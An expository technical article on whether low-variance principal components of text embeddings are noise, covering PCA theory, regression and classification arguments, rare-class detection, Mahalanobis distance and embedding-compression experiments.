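# Low-Variance Principal Components in Language Embeddings: Noise or Meaning?

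## Principal components and the assumption that the small ones are noise

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a statistical method that describes a set of vectors along new axes, ranked by how much the data vary along each one. In work on language, the vectors are usually embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to words, sentences or documents. A good model assigns similar lists to texts with similar meanings. *Comparison of Modern Multilingual Text Embedding Techniques for Hate Speech Detection Task* (Vaičiukynas, Danėnas and colleagues, 2026) compares six sentence encoders that produce between 256 and 1,024 numbers per text. Researchers also apply PCA to activations, the vectors that a language model computes internally as it processes text.

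PCA truncation shortens embeddings by keeping the top-ranked axes and dropping the rest. This saves storage and time whatever the dropped axes contain. But people often also claim that those axes held mostly noise, so dropping them does little harm and may even clean the data. Whether that is true depends on the data, the task, and, to a surprising degree, what "noise" means.

### From embeddings to principal components

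Embeddings are usually compared by cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of two vectors' matching coordinates, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. This equals the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

PCA works on a whole collection of embeddings. An invented example has four texts, each with an embedding of two numbers. Two texts are about football and two are about cooking, and each pair has one friendly text and one hostile one.

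| Text | Embedding | Minus the mean | Score on PC1 | Score on PC2 | After keeping PC1 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: football, friendly | (9, 7) | (4, 2) | 4.24 | 1.41 | (8, 8) |
| B: football, hostile | (7, 9) | (2, 4) | 4.24 | −1.41 | (8, 8) |
| C: cooking, friendly | (3, 1) | (−2, −4) | −4.24 | 1.41 | (2, 2) |
| D: cooking, hostile | (1, 3) | (−4, −2) | −4.24 | −1.41 | (2, 2) |

The mean of the four embeddings is (5, 5), and the third column subtracts it. The variance of the first coordinate is then the average of its squares, (16 + 4 + 4 + 16)/4 = 10, and the second coordinate gives 10 as well. The covariance of the two is the average of their products, (8 + 8 + 8 + 8)/4 = 8. It is positive because texts that are high on one coordinate tend to be high on the other. The covariance matrix collects these figures, with variances on the diagonal and covariances off it:

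| | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Coordinate 1** | 10 | 8 |
| **Coordinate 2** | 8 | 10 |

An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretch factor. Multiplying this matrix by (1, 1) gives (18, 18), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (2, −2). The two diagonals are therefore the eigenvectors, with eigenvalues 18 and 2, and they are the principal components, PC1 and PC2. A text's score on a component is its position along that direction. The eigenvalue is the variance of those scores, so the standard deviations of 4.24 and 1.41 square to about 18 and 2. The same method applied to 1,024 coordinates yields 1,024 components at right angles to one another, whose scores are uncorrelated across the sample.

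Explained variance is the share of the total variance that the kept components account for, here 18/20, or 90 per cent. Many researchers use it to decide how many components to keep. *LSEAD* (2026), for instance, describes a system that screens speech for early Alzheimer's disease and chooses the number of components by a grid search over thresholds of 90, 95, 97, 99 and 99.9 per cent. A component with 10 per cent of the variance also contributes 10 per cent of the average squared distance between two randomly drawn texts, because that average is twice the sum of the eigenvalues.

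In the example, a 90 per cent threshold would keep only PC1. Texts A and B would then land on the same point, (8, 8), and the cosine similarity between their centred vectors would rise from 0.8 to 1. This preserves topic but removes tone. If the second component had held rounding errors instead of tone, the covariance matrix, the eigenvalues and PC1's 90 per cent share of the variance would have been the same. PCA guarantees that no other linear projection onto the same number of dimensions comes closer to the original vectors in squared error (the average error here is 2, the discarded eigenvalue). This guarantee covers only geometry, because the calculation doesn't use labels such as "hostile".

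### The model under which small means noise

Treating low-variance components as noise requires an extra assumption, which textbooks state openly. *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) describes PCA as treating large-variance directions as the true signal and low-variance ones as noise. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) presents the same idea as a principle, "variance as informativeness". In *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis*, Shlens (2014) motivates it with a ball on a spring, filmed by three cameras at odd angles. Each frame yields six numbers, but the ball moves along one line, so any spread away from that line must come from the cameras, the air or friction. The inference is sound in this example because we already know from physics what the signal looks like, but Shlens calls the general assumption strong and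 sometimes incorrect.

Tipping and Bishop (1999), in *Probabilistic principal component analysis*, turned the intuition into an explicit model. Each observed vector t, with d coordinates, arises as

t = Wx + μ + ε

where x is a short vector of q hidden variables with q smaller than d, the matrix W spreads those variables over the d coordinates, μ is the mean, and ε is Gaussian noise with the same variance σ² in every direction. The covariance matrix is then WWᵀ + σ²I, with I the identity matrix. Its q largest eigenvalues are signal variance plus σ², and the other d − q all equal σ² exactly. Given q, the best estimate of the noise variance is simply the average of the discarded eigenvalues.

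If the model is right, truncation at q is well justified, because the discarded directions contain only noise. The kept directions contain noise too, since it has variance σ² in every direction, but keeping 64 directions out of 1,024 would still remove about 94 per cent of it.

This works only if the signal lies within the kept directions and has enough variance to be distinguishable from the noise variance σ², the sample is large enough to locate those directions, and the noise is equal in every direction. If the noise is unequal, a very noisy direction can outrank one with a faint signal. Factor analysis, a close relative of PCA, gives each coordinate its own noise variance, and Tipping and Bishop point out that its best-fitting signal directions then generally differ from the leading principal components. Fitting the model does not test whether the noise is equal. With q set to 1, fitting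 it to the four texts gives a noise variance of 2 and assigns tone to the noise.

The equal-noise model does help when data are scarce. Tipping and Bishop fitted several Gaussian models to 38 examples of virus data with 18 measurements each and estimated each model's prediction error on new examples. A model with two signal directions and one pooled noise variance had an error of 14.8. The full covariance matrix, which keeps every small eigenvalue as estimated, had an error of 3,193.5. With only 38 examples, the small eigenvalues mostly reflected chance variation in the sample, so averaging them greatly reduced the error.

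If the model holds for text embeddings, every component past the signal should have the same variance. *CART* (2026), a study of recurring narratives in parliamentary debate, lists the variance that its paragraph embeddings retain at various cut-offs. Those figures give an average of about 1.25 per cent of the variance per component for the first 25 components, about 0.086 per cent for components 201 to 250, and about 0.048 per cent for components 301 to 400. The variance is still falling well past component 200, the cut-off the study chose, and the figures show no clear point where it levels off into uniform noise. This does not prove that the tail carries meaning, because unequal noise would also produce a slope, and a finite sample spreads equal eigenvalues apart.

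### What "noise" can mean

The word covers at least three things, and an argument for discarding one of them need not work for another.

Sampling noise is variation that would not recur in a fresh sample or measurement. The spring example and the virus data both concern this kind of noise, and so does the best early evidence for truncating language vectors. In *A Solution to Plato's Problem*, Landauer and Dumais (1997) tested latent semantic analysis, a method that derives word vectors from a table of word counts. Their table had 60,768 rows for words and 30,473 columns for encyclopedia passages. They rescaled the counts, applied singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA that works on the table directly, and kept only the largest dimensions. They then tested the model on 80 multiple-choice synonym questions from an English test for foreign students. After correction for guessing,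 its score was 45 to 53 per cent with around 300 dimensions, 16 per cent with no reduction, and 13 per cent with two or three dimensions.

They attribute this to sampling. A different encyclopedia would have produced different counts, and in any finite text many related words never occur together. They compare the problem to a man estimating by eye the distances between three houses as 5, 5 and 8. Once his listener learns that the houses stand on one straight road, she can correct the figures to 4.5, 4.5 and 9. They add that if the road curves, the same correction makes the estimates worse. The experiment is good evidence that too many dimensions can hurt, but weaker evidence of where the noise starts, because limits on computing kept them from testing anything between 1,050 dimensions and the full table.

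Modern embeddings, by contrast, come from a trained network that has already compressed the raw text into a thousand or so numbers. An embedding model computes the same vector each time it is given the same sentence, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware, so a text's score on the 700th component is not measurement error in the ordinary sense. The 700th component itself still depends on sampling, because a researcher estimates its direction from a particular collection of texts, and another collection would give a somewhat different one.

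Nuisance variation is real and repeatable but irrelevant to the task. For example, two paraphrases get different vectors every time, and someone who cares only about their shared meaning may reasonably want to remove the difference. But this kind of noise need not lie in the small components. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a paper on simulated legal proceedings, includes a "denoising" step that removes large components instead. It takes the activations of 250 emotionally neutral stories, finds the largest principal components that together explain half of their variance, and removes those from the directions that represent emotions. With the cleaned directions, the correct emotion ranked 3.9 out of 23 on average for held-out stories, compared with 12 by chance. This result doesn't show how much the removal helped, because it compares the cleaned directions with chance rather than with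 the uncleaned ones. The reasoning behind the step is that, for someone interested in emotion, the high-variance content of neutral stories is a nuisance.

Redundancy is the third sense, and the least clear. Shlens's example is one length recorded in both metres and inches. PCA turns that pair into one component with all the variance and another with none, and dropping the second loses no information. When a discarded component has small but non-zero variance, its scores are uncorrelated with the kept scores across the sample. No linear formula can therefore predict it from them, and in that sense it is never a copy of what remains. It can still be redundant for a particular purpose. If hostile texts differ from friendly ones along both PC3 and PC300, a classifier may work just as well without PC300. Only a test on the property in question can establish that.

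### The assumption in current practice

Recent papers tend to run these senses together. Vaičiukynas and colleagues cut their embeddings to 64 components and describe this as linear noise filtering, on the ground that very low-variance directions "often correspond to noise or redundant information". Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, also keep 64 components, of activations from two large language models. They appeal to a widely held view that such vectors concentrate near a low-dimensional surface, so that a few components capture most of the task-relevant variation. The first half of that is a claim about variance and the second a claim about tasks, and the four texts above satisfy the first while failing the second for tone. (They did check that their main trends for one type of classifier stayed similar in the full space.)

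*Linear Dimensionality Reduction for Word Embeddings in Tabular Data Classification* (2025), which deals with job descriptions, gives the same advice for a different reason. It reports that accuracy rises sharply over the first ten components, infers that these carry useful information, and concludes that discarding the small ones may help "to reduce noise". But the usefulness of the large components is no evidence about the small ones. Miller-Golub, Coil and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers*, go further and score interpretability by how concentrated the variance is. They treat a network as more interpretable when its features need fewer components to reach 90 per cent of the variance.

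### Ways of measuring what truncation loses

Whether a discarded component mattered depends partly on the test. A semantic textual similarity benchmark scores a model by the correlation between its cosine similarities for sentence pairs and human ratings of how alike the sentences are. In a retrieval benchmark, the model ranks documents by similarity to each query and scores well when the relevant ones come near the top. *CART* uses no human labels. It reports neighbour retention, the share of a paragraph's ten nearest neighbours that remain after truncation, which was 34 per cent with 25 components, 81 per cent with 200 and 91 per cent with 400. All of these measures depend on overall distances or angles, and a single low-variance direction contributes very little to them.

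A linear probe is more sensitive to such a direction. It is a linear classifier that predicts one property from a vector using a weighted sum of the coordinates. Yao and colleagues use three kinds: the difference between the two class means, logistic regression, and a support vector machine. The last two learn their weights from labelled examples and can put a large weight on a coordinate that hardly varies. Probes and other detectors are commonly measured by AUROC, which Vaičiukynas and colleagues explain as the probability that a randomly chosen hateful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen neutral one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the four invented texts, a probe for hostility that uses PC2 has an AUROC of 1. After truncation to PC1, which keeps 90 per cent of the variance, no linear probe can do better than 0.5.

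## What statistical theory says about discarding small components

Dropping PC2 removed all the information about tone in the four invented texts, but averaging out the small eigenvalues of the virus data made predictions much better. A short calculation from regression shows how the two cases differ.

### What it costs to keep a component

Suppose someone wants to predict a number y for each text, say a hostility rating, from the text's scores on the principal components. Linear regression fits

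y = β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + … + ε

where s_k is the score on component k, β_k is its weight and ε is error with variance σ². The scores are uncorrelated, so the regression can estimate each weight on its own. With n texts, the variance of that estimate is about σ²/(nλ_k), where λ_k is the component's eigenvalue. A component with a hundredth of another's variance therefore has a weight with ten times the standard error. The trouble arises whenever some predictors nearly duplicate others, because the differences between them then hardly vary. Statisticians call this collinearity, and Cook (2007), in *Fisher Lecture*, a survey of dimension reduction in regression, names it as the main motive for regressing on principal components.

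For prediction, though, the small variance cancels out. The error in the weight multiplies a score whose variance is λ_k, so keeping component k adds about σ²/(nλ_k) × λ_k = σ²/n to the average squared error. Every component costs the same, whatever its size. In return it accounts for β_k²λ_k of the variance in y. Dropping it improves the predictions if

β_k²λ_k < σ²/n

and makes them worse otherwise, as long as there are many more texts than components.

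Cutting 1,024 components to 200 removes 824. If none of those helps to predict y, keeping them adds about 8 per cent to the squared error with 10,000 labelled texts and less than 1 per cent with 100,000. The extra error comes from overfitting, where the regression fits chance patterns in its sample. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), a textbook, says that clustering and regression perform significantly better in lower dimensions. The inequality shows that this is true for regression when labels are scarce and the dropped components explain little of the particular y.

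These results treat the components as known, but PCA also has to estimate them from a sample. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) summarizes three effects that the statisticians Johnstone and Paul described for data with many dimensions. Sample eigenvalues are more spread out than the true ones. They are also biased, with the largest being too large. And a sample eigenvector may not converge to the true one if the number of dimensions grows in proportion to the number of observations.

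These effects are large at the sizes common in work on embeddings. Take 4,096 texts with 1,024 coordinates each, and let the true variance be 1 in every direction. The ratio of coordinates to texts, γ, is then 1/4, and the sample eigenvalues range from about (1 − √γ)² = 0.25 to (1 + √γ)² = 2.25. A plot of them would show a ninefold decline where the truth is flat. Now give one direction a larger true variance λ. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) sets out the classical result, in which the squared cosine between this direction and the top sample component tends to

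(1 − γ/(λ − 1)²) / (1 + γ/(λ − 1))

provided that λ exceeds 1 + √γ, here 1.5. With λ = 2 the squared cosine is 0.6, and the sample eigenvalue is 2.5 instead of 2. With λ at 1.5 or less it falls to zero, which means, as *Sparse PCA* (2024) puts it, that the top sample component is asymptotically orthogonal to the direction it should have found.

Where many eigenvalues are nearly equal, as in the tail of an embedding's spectrum, the individual directions that PCA returns are close to arbitrary. This is a good reason to distrust interpretations of a single component, such as component 700, but a much weaker reason to think the tail contains only noise. A real direction that PCA fails to locate is still spread across many sample components, and dropping those components removes part of it.

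### Why large components often do predict

The inequality does not determine β_k. If the weights were about the same size in every direction, β_k²λ_k would shrink along with λ_k, and the smallest components would be the right ones to drop first. PCA can't guarantee this because it doesn't use y. Cook describes a long disagreement among statisticians over whether to expect it anyway. Mosteller and Tukey (1977) granted that a malicious person could invent a y that made the leading components look horrible, but they borrowed Einstein's words to describe nature as "tricky, but not downright mean". Cox (1968) saw "no logical reason" why the response should not be closely tied to the least important component.

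Li (2007), in *Comment*, a reply to Cook, asked whether the large components might tend to correlate more strongly with the response even if its relationship to the predictors were independent of their covariance. Li simulated the simplest case, with two predictors, by drawing a covariance matrix at random and then independently drawing the weights of a linear relationship. In 65 per cent of 200 such draws, PC1 correlated more strongly with the response than PC2 did. With a second way of generating the random matrix, the figure was 73.5 per cent.

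Artemiou and Li (2009), in *On Principal Components and Regression*, proved a version of this for any number of predictors. They showed that, of any two components, the higher-ranked one is more likely than not to have the larger squared correlation with the response. As Jones and Artemiou (2020) restate the assumptions in *On principal components regression with hilbertian predictors*, the covariance matrix is random and "orientationally uniform", so shuffling its eigenvalues among its eigenvectors would leave its distribution unchanged. The response is y = βᵀx + ε, a linear function of the predictors plus independent error of finite variance. The weight vector β is also random, independent of both the predictors and their covariance matrix, and has a nonzero chance of falling in any region of the space.

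The reason is visible in the formula for that squared correlation, which Cook gives for PC1 in his *Rejoinder* (2007) and which has the same form for every component:

ρ_k² = β_k²λ_k / (σ² + Σ β_j²λ_j)

The denominator is the same for all components, so the contest between two of them depends only on β_k²λ_k. If β favours no direction, the component with the larger λ starts ahead. Ni (2011) worked out by how much. When the distribution of β is the same in every direction, component i beats the lower-ranked component j with probability

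(2/π) · arctan √(λ_i/λ_j)

The probability is one half when the two eigenvalues are equal and 0.80 when one is 9 times the other. In the parliamentary embeddings of *CART*, the first 25 components had on average about 26 times the variance of components 301 to 400, which gives a probability of 0.88. Artemiou and Li (2013) extended the tendency to single-index models, in which the response may depend on the weighted sum βᵀx in a non-linear way. These models cover many yes-or-no labels, such as hostile or not.

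Jones and Artemiou also report a result by Hall and Yang (2010) that, when nothing is known about how the response relates to the components, keeping components in order of decreasing variance minimizes the worst-case error of a linear regression. The loss from dropping component k is again β_k²λ_k, so if one knows only an upper limit on the weights β_k, the largest possible loss is proportional to the component's variance λ_k.

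This argument is a reasonable defense of discarding small components by default, and it probably explains part of why truncation works as often as it does. But it concerns averages over many possible responses. Someone screening texts for hostility has a single β, which was fixed when the embedding model learned to represent hostile language, and no theorem about random draws constrains it. A β drawn without preference also spreads over all 1,024 directions, so such draws almost never produce a property that sits mainly in a few small components. The advantage of larger components can also be slight. Li called it modest, and with m predictors did not expect PC1's chance of being the best single predictor to be drastically larger than 1/m. Components with weaker correlations can still help predict the response, and several hundred of them may together make a noticeable difference.

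### Regressions in which the small components matter

In *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression*, Jolliffe (1982) argued against the rule that one should keep components with large variances and reject those with small ones, which he called a growing misconception. Several books and papers of the time had recommended the rule, and at least one credited it to earlier authors who had advised the opposite. Jolliffe gave four examples against the rule, but how often it fails in real data is an empirical question.

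| Example | Predictors | Small components that mattered | Their share of the predictors' variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical engineering | 9 | Eighth | 0.06% |
| Onset date of the Indian monsoon | 10 weather variables | Tenth | Under 1% |
| Economics | 6 | Fourth and fifth | 0.25% and 0.04% |
| Height of the cloud base at Cardiff Airport | 3 climate variables | Third | 0.4% |

In the monsoon study, the most useful components were, in order, the eighth, the second and the tenth. The eighth accounted for only 3 per cent of the predictors' variance but explained 24 per cent of the variation in the onset date.

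The cloud-base example is the most instructive because the physics explains it. Clouds form low when the air near the ground is humid. One measure of humidity is the gap between the air temperature and the dew point, the temperature at which that air would become saturated. The two temperatures rise and fall together, so PCA turns them into a large component that is roughly their sum and a small one that is roughly their difference. If they were the only predictors and had equal variances, a correlation of 0.992 between them would leave the difference with 0.4 per cent of the total variance. Jolliffe tested the idea on records from 1966 to 1973, with sea-surface temperature as a third variable. The component with the lowest variance was approximately the difference between air temperature and dew point, and it was easily the best predictor of cloud height.

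As in the weather example, whenever an outcome depends on the difference between two quantities that mostly move together, PCA will put the relevant direction among the lowest-variance components. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, compares this to a language model choosing between two likely next words.

Jolliffe concluded that such cases "may be rather common in practice". He had gone looking for his four examples, however, so they can't show how common such cases are, and he acknowledged that in the two best-known regressions of the time the original analyses had found only large components important. Berk (1984) examined six data sets and concluded the opposite. But in several of those, every predictor was positively correlated with all the others and with the response, which makes PC1 a kind of average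 and almost guarantees that it predicts well. PC1 has no such guarantee in text embeddings. Jolliffe's examples do show that a component with less than a thousandth of the variance can matter in ordinary data, so a low eigenvalue alone isn't enough reason to discard a component.

### Two groups in one sample

Many uses of embeddings involve classes, such as spam and genuine messages, more than a continuous response. Chang (1983), in *On Using Principal Components before Separating a Mixture of Two Multivariate Normal*, examined the practice of keeping the largest components before looking for clusters. Chang derived how the distance between two multivariate normal populations in a mixture relates to any chosen subset of components, and proved that the larger components need not contain more of that distance. In one generated data set, the components with the largest and smallest eigenvalues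 held the information. Keeping only the top few would have lost part of the separation, and adding more in order of size would not have recovered it until the last component was included.

The algebra behind this takes only a few lines. Let a share p of the texts belong to class 1 and the rest to class 0. Call the difference between the two class means δ, and the covariance within each class W (if the classes differ in covariance, W is their weighted average). The overall mean lies between the class means, at a distance of (1 − p)δ from class 1 and pδ from class 0. The spread of the class means around it therefore adds

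p(1 − p)²δδᵀ + (1 − p)p²δδᵀ = p(1 − p)δδᵀ

to the covariance, and the total that PCA works on is

W + p(1 − p)δδᵀ

The class difference adds variance in only one direction, and the amount depends on how common each class is. *Theoretical Analysis for the CommSense Measurement System* (2025) covers the case most favorable to PCA, where the classes are equally common and the variation within them is the same in every direction. The added term is then ¼δδᵀ, PC1 points along the class difference, and classification gets easier as PC1's eigenvalue rises further above the others. But if the within-class variation W varies by direction, other directions can rank above the class difference, and if one class is rare, the added variance is nearly zero.

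An example with an uneven W has variances of 9 and 1 within each class along two axes, and class means that differ by 2 along the second. With equal shares the total variances are 9 and 1 + ¼ × 4 = 2. PC1 holds 82 per cent of the variance and nothing about the classes, while PC2 separates them with d = 2. In general, the contribution of component k to telling the classes apart grows with

θ_k = (a_k · δ)² / λ_k

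where a_k is the component's unit vector. The eigenvalue is in the denominator, so for a given gap between the class means a small component separates better than a large one. *Large-Sample Properties of Blind Estimation of the Linear Discriminant Using Projection Pursuit* (2021) illustrates the extreme case with 100 simulated points from two normal groups. Several methods that search for the separating direction without labels gave much the same answer, but the direction from PCA contained no information about the groups. Real measurements can behave similarly. In satellite data with seven spectral bands, Townshend (1984) found that the seventh component, with under 0.1 per cent of the variance, was important for telling types of land cover apart.

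### A rare class

The factor p(1 − p) matters most when one class is scarce. Suppose that one text in a thousand belongs to a rare class and that its mean lies five within-class standard deviations from the mean of the others, so p = 0.001 and d = 5. Relative to the within-class variance along δ, the total is

1 + p(1 − p)d² = 1 + 0.000999 × 25 ≈ 1.025

The rare class raises the variance by 2.5 per cent, too little to stand out in a list of eigenvalues. Yet the direction separates the classes almost perfectly. If scores along it are normally distributed with the same standard deviation in both classes, and are measured in units of that standard deviation, the score of a random rare text minus that of a random ordinary one has mean d and variance 2. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, which is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.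 For d = 5, it is about 0.9998.

| Share of the rarer class | Total variance along δ, relative to within-class | AUROC along δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.025 | 0.9998 |
| 0.01 | 1.25 | 0.9998 |
| 0.1 | 3.25 | 0.9998 |
| 0.5 | 7.25 | 0.9998 |

Such a high AUROC can overstate how useful a detector of rare texts is, since even a small false-alarm rate may produce more false alarms than correct detections. Here the direction would still be useful in practice. A threshold four standard deviations above the mean for ordinary texts would catch 84 per cent of the rare texts, and about 96 per cent of the texts above it would be rare.

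Whether truncation keeps the direction depends on the proportions of the two classes in the sample. Suppose the direction's within-class variance is 0.048 per cent of the total, the average for components 301 to 400 in *CART*. If one text in a thousand belongs to the rare class, the direction has 0.049 per cent of the variance and falls well outside that study's cut-off at 200 components. If the classes are equally common, it has about 0.35 per cent, four times the average for components 201 to 250, and is safely inside the cut-off. The texts' embeddings and the gap between the classes are the same in both cases. Someone who fits PCA on a general corpus and then applies the truncation to a balanced test set may therefore discard a direction that PCA on the test set would have kept.

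More data from the same source would not help PCA much. If the within-class variance is the same in every direction, the threshold of 1 + √γ applies, and a relative variance of 1.025 exceeds it only when γ is below about 0.0006. With 1,024 coordinates, PCA would need more than 1.6 million texts before its top component began to align with the rare-class direction. Labels make that direction much easier to find. With 100 labelled rare texts and many ordinary ones, subtracting one class mean from the other gives a direction whose squared cosine with δ is about 0.71. The classes are about 4.2 standard deviations apart along it, which gives an AUROC of roughly 0.998. A linear probe can therefore easily find a direction that PCA is practically unable to detect, provided that truncation has not already removed it.

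### Why distance-based scores barely register the loss

When truncation removes something this useful, similarity scores mostly don't show it, because the average squared distance between two random texts is twice the sum of the eigenvalues. Each text's score on component k has variance λ_k, so the difference between two independent scores has mean zero and variance 2λ_k, and squared distances add up over perpendicular directions. Dropping components with 5 per cent of the variance therefore removes only 5 per cent of the average squared distance, regardless of what those components encode.

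*Mathematics of Data Science* illustrates this with a photograph of 1,224 by 1,632 pixels. It treats the photograph as one matrix per colour and keeps only the largest terms of each matrix's singular value decomposition. The main features are visible with 10 terms, and with 100 the copy looks almost identical to the original, apart from flaws in details such as the curbstone. The discarded terms are small in squared error, but losing them matters if someone needs those details.

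The average also says little about texts that are already close. Scale the total variance to 100 and drop components that hold 5 of it. Two random texts then have an average squared distance of 200, of which 190 lies in the kept part and 10 in the dropped part. Now take a text Q and two candidates for its nearest neighbour:

| | Squared distance from Q, kept part | Dropped part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
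| Candidate A | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Candidate B | 8 | 1 | 9 |

A closely resembles Q in everything that varies a lot, such as topic, but in the dropped components it is as far from Q as a random text would be. B is nearer to Q in the full space, but A is nearer after truncation, which removes 71 per cent of the squared distance between A and Q. A swap like this would hardly change the score on a benchmark that mixes near and distant pairs, but it would lower a count of retained neighbours. This fits *CART*'s loss of about a fifth of each paragraph's neighbours at 200 components.

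### Dividing by the variance

Ordinary (Euclidean) distance favours large components because they contribute the most to the sum. Mahalanobis distance removes the advantage. For two vectors u and v from a distribution with covariance matrix C, *Noisy Data Visualization using Functional Data Analysis* (2024) defines it as

[(u − v)ᵀ C⁻¹ (u − v)]^½

The Mahalanobis distance between two vectors can be computed from their principal component scores by squaring the difference on each component, dividing by that component's eigenvalue, adding up the results and taking the square root. *The Mahalanobis distance for functional data with applications to classification* (2013) describes the distance from a vector to the mean as the ordinary length of the vector of standardised scores. Mahalanobis distance is therefore Euclidean distance after whitening. If PC1 has a standard deviation of 10 and PC2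 has one of 1, a move of 5 units along either component covers the same Euclidean distance, but the Mahalanobis distance is 0.5 along PC1 and 5 along PC2.

Under Mahalanobis distance, each component contributes 2 to the average squared distance between random texts, whatever its eigenvalue. If 824 of 1,024 components hold 5 per cent of the variance, dropping them removes 5 per cent of the average squared Euclidean distance but 80 per cent of the average squared Mahalanobis distance. Neither figure measures lost meaning, because the first weights directions by their variance and the second weights them all equally, which is no better founded as a guide to their importance.

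Mahalanobis distance does not solve the problem of the rare class either. Measured from the ordinary mean with the within-class covariance, an ordinary text has an average squared distance of 1,024, with a standard deviation of about 45. A rare text with d = 5 has an average of 1,049. The shift of 25 is a little over half a standard deviation, which gives an AUROC of about 0.65 if the scores are normal, compared with 0.9998 for the same classes along δ itself. The distance adds up 1,024 directions, only one of which is related to the rare class, and the variation in the other 1,023 hides most of the shift. Getting the better result requires labels or some other knowledge of where to look.

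Dividing by small eigenvalues also brings back the estimation problem. In the sample of 4,096 texts with equal true variances, the smallest estimated eigenvalue was about a quarter of the true one, so Mahalanobis distance would give squared differences along that component about four times too much weight. One remedy is to add a constant κ to every eigenvalue before dividing. Ridge regression does something similar for prediction by multiplying the ordinary estimate of each weight by λ_k/(λ_k + κ). With κ = 0.1, a component with variance 10 keeps 99 per cent of its weight, one with variance 0.1 keeps half, and one with variance 0.01 keeps 9 per cent. Ridge regression still assumes that large components matter more, but unlike truncation, it lets a small component influence the prediction if its relation to the response is strong enough.

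## Compression experiments: average scores and losses on single texts

Removing low-variance components barely changes similarity scores, so benchmark results should stay good after truncation whether those components held noise or something useful. Experiments can still show how short an embedding can get before performance drops on each kind of task. A few also delete part of the embedding at random, which helps in judging whether the low-variance components are noise.

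### Deleting coordinates and truncating components

Many of these experiments delete coordinates instead of using PCA. They drop some of the numbers in each embedding and keep the rest unchanged. A coordinate is usually a mixture of many principal components, so deleting it removes a little of each, including the high-variance ones, whereas PCA truncation removes only the low-variance ones.

In the four invented texts, deleting the second coordinate leaves 9, 7, 3 and 1. The two football texts still score higher than the two cooking texts, and within each topic the friendly text is still 2 above the hostile one. A friendly text scores higher than a hostile one in three of the four possible pairs. The remaining coordinate therefore detects tone with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.5 after truncation to PC1.

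With longer embeddings, deleting coordinates at random makes cosine similarity less accurate in much the same way as a smaller sample makes a poll less accurate. If the numbers within an embedding behave roughly like random draws, a cosine of ρ computed from m of D coordinates typically misses its full value by about

(1 − ρ²) · √(1/m − 1/D)

For D = 3,584 and ρ = 0.5, this error is about 0.03 with 512 coordinates and 0.13 with 32. A difference of 0.3 between two topics would usually still be detectable with either number of coordinates, but two documents whose similarity to a query differs by 0.02 could easily switch order in the ranking.

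Random deletion also does less harm to the detection of a rare class. In the earlier example with d = 5, if the variance within each class is the same in every direction and the class difference is spread evenly over the coordinates, deleting half the coordinates reduces the separation from 5 to about 3.5. The best linear probe still has an AUROC of about 0.994, compared with 0.5 if PCA truncation discards the direction of the class difference.

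### How far prompt-based embeddings can shrink

Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, studied models that take an instruction along with the text, such as "Classify the given comments as either toxic or not toxic". The largest were gte-Qwen2, with 3,584 coordinates, and E5-mistral and SFR-Embedding-2_R, with 4,096 each. For comparison, they included smaller models, some of which take only a short prefix or no prompt. In the main experiments, they kept only the first d coordinates.

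The experiments used 21 English datasets. In five of them, a logistic regression trained on the embeddings classifies texts, mostly by sentiment. Three test whether clusters of nearby embeddings match known categories, six test retrieval, and seven test semantic similarity against human ratings. The retrieval score is nDCG@10, which is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top of the first ten results. In the simplest case, a relevant document at rank r adds 1/log₂(r + 1) to the total, which is 1 at the first rank, 0.5 at the third and 0.29 at the tenth. Dividing the total by the highest total possible for that query gives a score between 0 and 1, which some papers multiply by 100.

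For gte-Qwen2, Tsukagoshi and Sasano also tried PCA and a random choice of coordinates. These are the average scores out of 100:

| Task | Method | 2 kept | 8 kept | 32 kept | 128 kept | 512 kept | All 3,584 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | First coordinates | 76.3 | 85.7 | 87.2 | 86.9 | 87.1 | 87.2 |
| | PCA | 84.9 | 85.2 | 85.3 | 85.4 | 85.4 | |
| Clustering | First coordinates | 22.9 | 56.1 | 66.1 | 67.5 | 68.1 | 68.4 |
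| | PCA | 38.6 | 62.9 | 67.8 | 68.4 | 68.3 | |
| Retrieval | First coordinates | 0.4 | 4.8 | 41.4 | 62.2 | 67.6 | 69.2 |
| | PCA | 1.5 | 15.3 | 45.5 | 63.0 | 68.0 | |
| Similarity | First coordinates | 38.4 | 66.5 | 78.2 | 81.5 | 83.4 | 84.8 |
| | PCA | 33.4 | 61.9 | 75.2 | 83.5 | 85.3 | |

With eight coordinates, or 0.2 per cent of the embedding, classification came within 1.5 points of the full score. Two coordinates of gte-Qwen2 beat all 1,024 of E5-large, an older model that takes only a prefix. Retrieval needed many more coordinates, losing 1.6 points with 512, 7 with 128 and 28 with 32. The rough error formula would predict this, because retrieval depends on small differences between documents, and each query in these datasets came with 250 irrelevant documents chosen to look relevant.

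The instruction probably explains much of the result for classification. It names the property to be classified, which may lead the model to make that property a large part of the embedding. That would also explain why the two largest principal components alone scored 84.9. Older models without such instructions were less robust. E5-large lost about 13 points on clustering when cut to 128 coordinates, while gte-Qwen2 lost less than one. These scores are therefore weak evidence that compression preserves a property the instruction does not mention.

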